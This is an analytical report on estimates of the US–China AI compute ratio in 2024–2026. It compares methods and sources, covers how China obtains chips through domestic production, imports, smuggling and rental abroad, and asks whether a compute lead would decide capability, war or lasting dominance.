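# The US–China compute ratio, and whether a five-to-one disadvantage would decide an AI-enabled military competition

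## What does it mean to say that America has five times China's compute?

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the computing power available for training and running AI models. The United States has the most of any country, several times as much as China, which is second. In 2025 "five to one" became a common figure for the gap, and people now use it in arguments about trade, who will build the most capable AI, and who would win a war in which both sides relied on AI. The figure comes from an estimate of how much specialised hardware each country had in 2024 and early 2025. The conclusions one can draw from it depend on exactly what one counts and what one thinks the hardware is useful for.

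### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input such as a question or a photograph. Nearly all of the procedure is multiplication and addition, and most of these operations can be done at the same time. AI chips, or accelerators, do a great many of them at once. This makes them far more effective for AI than ordinary processors, as explained in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia.

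Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting its parameters to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer to a user takes a little compute, so serving a billion users takes a lot. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (which includes training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI, is the source of much of the public evidence on compute.

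A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second at a common level of precision. Dean's estimate for a large OpenAI training run in 2024 uses both measures. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10^27 FLOP in four months (roughly 10^7 seconds). In practice, chips run at perhaps a third of full speed, so the run comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer with a fifth as many H100s, or 20,000, would need twenty months for the same run. This comparison simplifies a five-to-one disadvantage between countries, because no country puts all its chips into one run.

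Chips vary a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They usually divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips, as in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). (Bits are the binary digits used to represent each number; using fewer makes the numbers less precise but usually makes arithmetic faster.) Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

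An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic. Chips also have to fetch numbers from memory and pass results to each other, and they do no useful work while waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's link between chips is over ten times faster than the standard connection on the Ascend 910C, a leading chip from China's Huawei. Huawei has since built its own network, but it still has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate what Chinese hardware can do in a large training run.

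### Stock and flow, owners and users

A ratio can compare stocks, meaning the compute installed at a given date, or flows, meaning the compute each side adds in a year. The distinction matters because most of the world's AI compute is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since installation takes time. The stock had tripled within that year. A ratio of stocks goes out of date quickly at that pace. If one country has five units and another has one, and over the next year the first triples its stock while the second doubles its own, the ratio rises from five to one to 7.5 to one.

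The ratio also depends on whether compute is counted by location, ownership or use, since a chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and be used by customers in a third. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. For China, the difference between ownership and use is large enough to change the headline figure. Dean estimated that China's four biggest internet companies owned about 9% of world compute, but that Chinese use accounted for 14%. For the second figure, he assumed that Chinese customers were using about half of the compute in his "rest of the world" category, much of which is in Malaysia and Singapore.

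American companies design most advanced AI chips, with Nvidia well ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build, and the South Korean firm SK Hynix is the largest supplier of the fast memory they need. China's dependence on this supply chain allowed the US government to restrict its access to chips. On 7 October 2022, Washington announced export controls that block Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the controls as a landmark in relations between the two countries. The government has revised the rules several times since, and a substantial number of chips have reached China despite them.

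### Where the figure comes from

The best-known version of the five-to-one claim is in *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to readers who thought its scenario *AI 2027* had underestimated China. The group estimated that, as of 2024, the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development, five times China's share of about 15%, with the remaining 10% in the rest of the world. It expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, even allowing for continued smuggling and growth in China's own chipmaking.

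Dean's supplement puts China's share slightly lower, at 12% to 14%. With the American share still at 75%, the ratio would be between 5.4 and 6.3. Small errors in the Chinese share change the ratio a good deal because that share is the denominator.

The AI Futures Project cited a dataset of AI supercomputers as agreeing with its estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) built such a dataset from company announcements, existing lists and other public sources, covering about 500 systems that entered service from 2019 onwards. It found 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, gave nearly the same shares for May 2025, and other publications then repeated them. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, attributes shares of 70% and 15% to Epoch AI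 and describes the gap as about fivefold. In June 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still quoting the May 2025 figure of "almost three-quarters" for the United States, although the world's stock of AI compute had multiplied since then.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution. They still think the country shares are probably robust because they could check them against other data. The two sources are also not fully independent, since Dean's acknowledgements include Pilz and one of his co-authors, Lennart Heim. The country shares are based on where the machines are located, so they don't show who owns or uses them.

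The ratio also depends on the unit. In 16-bit operations per second, the American machines in the dataset total 9.1 × 10^20 and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8 to one. In H100-equivalents, the same machines total 850,000 and 110,000, nearly eight to one. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents probably because the conversion gives more weight to chips that run faster at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit, and fewer of the chips in China do.

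Other ratios were in circulation at the same time. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, includes a chart that gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a little over six to one, while the text puts American capacity at roughly ten times China's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also uses "five times", but to compare the best American chip with Huawei's best, so its figure does not depend on how many chips each country owns.

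Five to one is a reasonable round number for AI chips located in the two countries in 2024 and early 2025, but a poor guide to late 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 despite the five-to-one ratio. The group reasons that each country's chips are split among many companies and uses, while progress depends on how much compute one project can gather. It imagines China pooling 10% of the world's compute in a national effort, against 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The American company would then have 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the group calls a "modest" lead.

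### Three senses of "decisive"

The same text makes much larger claims about what depends on compute. It says that limits on compute will probably remain "decisive" against any plausible Chinese advantage in talent. It mentions that advanced chips could serve to develop narrow AI systems for military use. And it says that, if near-term AI progress determines the future, small differences in the enforcement of chip controls could separate "total American domination of the future" from total Chinese domination. These are different claims, and evidence for one can easily fail to support the others. A compute advantage might be decisive in any of these senses:

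- (a) **Capability.** It secures a lead in model capability: American developers have better models than Chinese developers, by a margin that matters, for as long as the advantage lasts.
- (b) **War.** It wins a war for the side that has it, or deters the other side from starting one.
- (c) **Lasting dominance.** It gives its holder a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and to keep that lead. The usual term for this is a decisive strategic advantage.

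Much of the public argument leaves unclear which of these senses is meant. In written testimony for a House select committee hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that the United States would hold "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). His claim is closest to the capability sense, and it depends heavily on that condition. RAND uses the word differently when it denies that China's catching up on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, would be "strategically decisive". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, which could mean either (b) or (c). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends.

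### From a count of chips to each outcome

Getting from five to one to any of these outcomes takes several steps.

1. **From the national total to a single project.** Enough of the American compute has to be available to one developer, or to the government, for the national advantage to show up where the best models get made. Five times as many chips across fifty companies might leave the strongest project on each side about level.
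2. **From compute to capability.** The extra compute has to produce better models, and China must not be able to close the gap by other means, such as more efficient algorithms, stolen model weights (the trained parameters) or training on the outputs of American models. If both steps hold, the advantage is decisive for capability.
3. **From capability to military power.** There have to be military tasks that better models, or more copies of them, perform much better. The armed forces also have to adopt the systems in time. A model that is six months ahead on a coding test may make no difference to a missile battery that runs on ten-year-old software.
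4. **From military power to the result of a war.** The gain has to outweigh whatever else the two sides bring, including ships, drones, factories, geography and nuclear weapons. For deterrence, China's leaders would also have to believe in the gain beforehand, which is awkward if the systems are secret. If this step holds as well, the advantage is decisive in war.
5. **From the result to permanence.** The loser has to be unable to recover, copy the technology or sabotage it. Only then does the advantage bring lasting dominance.

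Each further step lowers the odds, so a person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance given that the earlier ones held, the odds would be 64% for capability, 41% for war and 33% for lasting dominance.

These odds cover only one of at least three routes. RAND focuses on quantity, comparing compute to production lines. A country with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make nearly as many products. On this view, China could build models as good as America's best but run far fewer copies of them for drug discovery, logistics or AI research. That disadvantage might matter in a long war even if the capability gap had vanished, so sense (b) doesn't strictly require sense (a).

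The other route is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's strength in drones and humanoid robots would look less impressive if American models passed that threshold while Chinese models were still approaching it. In that case, the lead in capability would outweigh the ordinary military balance, and steps 3 to 5 would more or less become a single step.

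In May 2026, JPMorganChase's research centre described the two countries' strategies as different bets on whether capability converts into power in this way. It said the United States is betting that the most advanced models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption and the integration of AI into physical systems will matter more.

The superintelligence route also depends heavily on timing. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would take over AI research and speed up their own improvement, and it expects Chinese chipmaking to still be catching up then. If that period comes in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

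## How large is the ratio now, and why do the estimates disagree?

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range between about three to one and 49 to one, and one Chinese institute has put China ahead. Most of the spread comes from differences in method rather than disagreement about chip sales. Analysts differ on which chips to count as China's, how to compare weak chips with strong ones, and whether to compare all installed compute or only one year's output. The best single estimate for total compute in late 2026 is about seven to one.

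### Four ratios from one set of data

Much of the recent work starts from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, which *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes as a record of shipments by the major chip designers. The data put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that total, or about 14.2 million. Google alone owned about 5 million. If Chinese companies owned just over 5%, the US–China ratio was 13 or 14 to one, before counting any other American owners.

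According to Epoch AI, that Chinese share covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and those made by China's smaller chipmakers. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count all of these. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. It gives a figure for each kind of chip, so adding the categories one at a time shows how the ratio falls. This table always uses the five companies' 14.2 million for the American side.

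| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% | 12 to 1 |
| The same, plus other Chinese makers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% | 10 to 1 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% | 5 to 1 |

The top row is close to Epoch's 5% because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch. The two sources draw the boundary in different places, so they don't really contradict each other. All four ratios are somewhat rough because the American side omits companies such as xAI and may include some machines Chinese customers rent.

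Which row to use depends on the question. An estimate of what Chinese developers can train and run today should include rented chips. For a war, I would be reluctant to include them without a discount, because the owners could cut off Chinese customers on the first day and most of the machines are outside China. There is no agreed figure for how large that discount should be.

The bottom two rows are also the least certain. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips runs from about 194,000 to 1.35 million H100-equivalents, and its range for rented ones from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Both come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst picks a plausible range for each unknown and a computer draws random values from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of totals, so the results depend on the ranges chosen. ChinaTalk raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000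 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch's own estimate of smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000, and using it in the table lowers the third ratio from eight to one to seven to one.

These choices matter for policy. In December 2025 the chair of the House Select Committee on China proposed a threshold that would cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Going by the table, China was already below such a cap if one counts only legal imports and Huawei chips, and at twice the cap if one counts everything Chinese companies could use. (The actual proposal also considered memory and networking.)

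### Two checks on the Chinese total

A day after its count of chips, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do. Nick Corvino added up the compute needed to serve chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and got about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000.

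For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% for under-reporting, and scaled the result up to include the country's other developers. That came to 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year, or a pool of 128,000 chips that train for about four months of the year. The two pools together contain roughly 558,000 chips. He divided that number by 20%, his guess at how much of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, and got a total of 2.8 million chips.

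The two ChinaTalk authors didn't share their numbers until they had finished, so the match looks like strong confirmation. I don't think it is.

Using 10% instead of 20% would raise the answer to 5.6 million, and using 30% would lower it to 1.9 million. The last division also seems to count idle time twice. The 20% is the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The compute in actual use is about 271,000 H100-equivalents, with 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (the 298 million hours spread over the year). Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

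Chinese official statistics offer a better check, but their units are easy to misread. They are given in exaflops (EFLOPS), or 10^18 operations per second. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) quotes the industry ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS of "intelligent" (AI) computing power at the end of 2024. Six months later the official total was 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit operations, according to Tao. China's stock can't have grown almost ninefold in half a year, so the earlier figure most likely refers to 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly.

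CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 EFLOPS. If these are also 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, at about 10^15 operations per second each. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million. The two figures rest on different evidence, so their agreement is more convincing than that between ChinaTalk's own two estimates.

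### From chips to H100-equivalents

The lowest of the American estimates is a count of chips that doesn't adjust for their performance. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to one. The numbers come from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and exclude smuggled chips and foreign clouds. CSIS points out that the gap in compute is wider than the gap in chips, because the American chips are better.

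How much wider? ChinaTalk's figures supply the weights. It converts 1,495,352 of Nvidia's H20s, a chip slowed down to comply with export rules, into 223,658 H100-equivalents, so one H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. The same division gives an average of 0.65 for the A800 and H800, two earlier Nvidia chips for the Chinese market, and 0.56 for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Applying these weights to CSIS's Chinese chips gives:

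| Chips in China (CSIS) | Number | Weight | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.65 | 514,000 |
| H20 and similar | 1,900,000 | 0.15 | 285,000 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,900,000 | 0.56 | 1,064,000 |
| Total | 4,590,000 | 0.41 on average | 1,863,000 |

If the average American chip is worth one H100, the ratio is 14.3 million H100-equivalents to 1.86 million, or 7.7 to one. That is two and a half times the previous ratio, for the same hardware. The assumption is about right, since Epoch's estimate of 14.2 million H100-equivalents for the five largest owners nearly equals CSIS's count of American chips.

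The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counts as a full H100, China's total rises to about 3.5 million and the ratio comes back down, to 4.1 to one. This calculation favors China because the newest American chips also have faster memory than the H100, and it doesn't adjust for that.

CSIS's count of China's chips is probably too high. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, finds about 237,500 A800s and H800s, less than a third of CSIS's number, and 1.25 million Huawei chips, compared with CSIS's 1.9 million. CSIS also assumed that Nvidia would keep selling H20s through 2025, but sales stopped in April.

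Mixing units can distort the ratio more than miscounting chips. CSIS also compares 2.21 million H100s at five American developers with China's target of 300 EFLOPS for a national computing network, and finds a gap of about thirty to one. That calculation assumes 4 petaflops per H100, Nvidia's headline speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed of about 1 petaflop, the gap would be about seven to one.

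Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the broadest chip count when he argued on a podcast in April 2026 that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips and could simply connect more of them. As ChinaTalk replied, a figure like that includes the chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training a model.

### What peak speed leaves out

H100-equivalents are better than chip counts, but they still ignore everything except peak arithmetic.

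During inference, a chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than multiplying them. This is why the H20 performs so much better than its weight of 0.15 suggests. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The newest chips have evidently improved more in memory and networking than in arithmetic. American companies buy most of these chips, so a ratio based on arithmetic probably understates the American lead in agentic inference, even though it also undervalues China's older H20s.

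The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also affects the ratio. Nvidia's B300, a flagship chip of its Blackwell generation, runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older Hopper generation can't calculate in 4-bit at all. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found no sign in December 2025 that developers were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale. If they learn to, effective American compute will grow without new hardware.

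Software limits how much of a chip's rated speed its owner can use. The Institute for Progress describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and says that developers have trained Chinese models overwhelmingly on American chips. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether Chinese chips deliver their advertised performance. Adjusting for any shortfall would widen the ratio, but there isn't enough independent testing to say by how much.

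The last problem is that national totals include idle machines, so a half-used data centre adds as much as a fully used one. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a Chinese study of AI computing centres, found that their workloads vary widely and that the centres built by local governments and state-owned companies have particular room for improvement. American chips also sit idle while they wait to be installed.

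### The count that puts China ahead

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) quotes a white paper that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The white paper comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry.

CAICT builds its totals from servers. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) estimated general-purpose compute from servers alone, without PCs or phones. The next edition, *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, reported that China had shipped 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers over six years. It put the country's total compute at 202 EFLOPS, a third of the world's. Most of the servers are general-purpose machines that nobody would use to train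 a large model.

The 39% refers only to the "intelligent" part, so ordinary servers can't explain it, but the figure's age might. Six years is a long window when the world stock of this hardware tripled in 2025 alone, and Qian and Liu don't say which year the shares describe. If the shares date from around 2022, they mostly reflect machines bought before the chatbot boom and the export controls.

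The shares can't be right for the end of 2025. If the official 1,590 EFLOPS were 39% of the world's AI compute, the world total would have equaled about 4.1 million H100s, fewer than Google alone owned. The National Data Administration itself ranks China second.

### One year's production

The largest ratios compare how much compute each country gains in a year. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would, if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. The lower figure uses Blackwell chips' 8-bit speeds, and the higher figure uses their 4-bit speeds.

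This ratio comes from a scenario and depends mostly on the scenario's assumptions. With unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip nearly six times as powerful as the H20, the Institute's ratio drops to between 1.2 and 6.7 to one. Smuggling also continued in 2026, so the true ratio for the year must be lower than the scenario's.

Comparing chip producers gives different ratios again. Hudson Institute cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that American production in 2026 would equal 6.89 million B300s, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. These ratios are probably higher because American companies sell part of their output to other countries. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and CFR reached 4% even on the very generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips. Both figures put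 Nvidia's lead over Huawei at 25 to one or more, without counting Google's or Amazon's chips.

None of these figures describes what the two countries have. China's stock includes years of legal imports, and its companies can still rent.

### The ratio in late 2026

Epoch's newest dataset, from 27 October 2026, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. This approach avoids a bias in lists of known data centres, which miss more in China than elsewhere. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used such a list, treats its Chinese values as lower bounds. But customs records sort chips by location, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia does not count as Chinese.

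The Institute for Progress does count such chips. Its autumn 2026 estimate is 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, and includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign clouds, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access.

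The revised model in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) implies a larger total, about 6 million H100-equivalents. It puts rented compute at roughly 1.2 million, or about a fifth of China's supply.

The American total for the same date has to be extrapolated. Epoch finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, cumulative world sales would have reached roughly 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026, and the American share, 72%, would be about 32 million. That is seven times the Institute for Progress's figure for China and a little over five times ChinaTalk's. For scale, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

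The Institute for Progress also gives a much higher figure, a roughly sixteen-fold American advantage. This can't be a ratio of national totals, because sixteen times 4.6 million is 74 million, far more than the whole world had. ServerNews describes it as an advantage in computing capacity for training. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a financial news site, says the Institute used it to estimate how many months ahead American models would be if Chinese developers could not learn from their outputs. Neither source specifies whether the figure compares the largest training runs or all training compute. It is best used, with care, only for questions about model capability.

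| Source | What it compares | Date | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips | 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| CSIS | Number of accelerators, unweighted | End of 2025 (projected) | 3 to 1 |
| CSIS, converted above | The same chips in H100-equivalents | End of 2025 (projected) | 8 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Compute owned, without smuggled or rented chips | End of 2025 | 13 or 14 to 1 |
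| ChinaTalk | Compute available to Chinese users, against five US owners | Around the start of 2026 | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Location of compute delivered since 2022 | October 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, with the US total extrapolated | Compute available to Chinese users, against compute in the US | Autumn 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, with the US total extrapolated | The same | November 2026 | 5 to 1 |
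| Institute for Progress | Compute for training | Autumn 2026 | 16 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in one year, without exports or smuggling | 2026 (projected) | 21 to 49 to 1 |
| CAICT, quoted by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent" capacity | Not stated | 0.8 to 1 |

For total compute in late 2026, a range of five to ten to one is defensible. The familiar five to one is the end of that range most favourable to China, and it corresponds to ChinaTalk's larger estimate of what Chinese companies can use. The ratio could fall slightly below five if many of the newest American chips have not yet been installed. Counts that exclude rented chips fall towards the high end. Without those chips, the Institute for Progress's total for China drops to about 3.6 million, and the ratio rises to nine to one. Poor software and idle data centres in China could push the effective ratio past ten,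 but nobody has measured their effects well enough to estimate it.

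## Where does China get its compute, and is the gap widening?

Chinese companies get AI compute by buying chips made in China, importing foreign chips legally, smuggling the ones Washington won't license, and renting chips in data centres abroad. In 2026 legal imports nearly stopped, and in November the United States moved against renting. Chinese chip production is growing, but from a low base. The US–China compute ratio, about seven to one in late 2026, will probably reach ten to one or more by the end of 2027.

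The table compares two estimates of how much compute China gets from each source, in H100-equivalents. ServerNews reported the Institute for Progress's figures for total and rented compute, and the Hindustan Times reported the institute's figure for the share of smuggled chips.

| Channel | ChinaTalk, around the start of 2026 | Institute for Progress, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 0.91 million (32%) | 2.7 million (58%), with legal imports |
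| Legal imports | 0.46 million (16%) | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million (16%) | 0.9 million (20%) |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million (36%) | 1.0 million (22%) |
| Total | 2.85 million | 4.6 million |

### Chips made in China

Huawei shipped 812,000 of the roughly 1.6 million AI chips that Chinese companies sold in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came next with 265,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The average Ascend is equivalent to 0.59 of an Nvidia H100 and the average Nvidia chip to 3.9, so Huawei's expected output is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million.

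Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make the chips it designs. SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones that print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than 50% of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

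Low yields probably explain why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower rated speed than the older 910C. The 910C has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. If half of all 400 mm² dies worked, only 32% of 665 mm² dies would. Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, according to CFR, and Epoch expects the last of them to be used up in 2026.

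Memory is an even tighter limit. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

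Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much this matters:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. They suit the first stage of inference, when a model reads its input, better than the second, when it writes its answer.
- 510,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or obtained from smugglers.
- 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

A third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to get again.

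Sources disagree about whether SMIC has capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could get millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers, a third of the 60,000 a month it expected SMIC to produce on advanced processes in 2026. But a Maybank analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Both could be right, since SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, and a memory shortage would also make buyers wait.

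Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December CFR assumed 800,000, a deliberately aggressive figure that was double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about that many. An error of the same size in the 2026 figure would still leave Huawei below 8% of Nvidia's output.

DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Hindustan Times. Success would show that Chinese chips can handle large training runs, but it wouldn't increase their supply.

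### Legal imports

China has legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. H20s, whose sales stopped in April 2025, make up nearly half of that total.

The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China, and issued licensing rules the following month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. According to CFR, exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order and that nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes.

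Few H200s have reached China. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that none had arrived by April. Over the summer, American officials called the number shipped "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

Beijing is partly responsible. It has urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, The Straits Times reports. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so by that measure the consignment equals two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. Letting it in would raise the Institute for Progress's total for China by 13%.

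China has turned away Nvidia chips even though it is so short of compute. CFR thought its earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Feith suggests that some officials want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others are holding out for Blackwells. Favoring Huawei makes sense if Beijing expects a long contest, because China's chipmakers need large orders to improve. Meanwhile, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

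### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). It derives the estimate in two ways.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch discounts this for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, to get about 530,000. The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, to get about 700,000. Epoch blends the two estimates, with more weight on diversion.

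Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch uses a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also make up nine-tenths of the allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be outside China, the diversion estimate would fall considerably.

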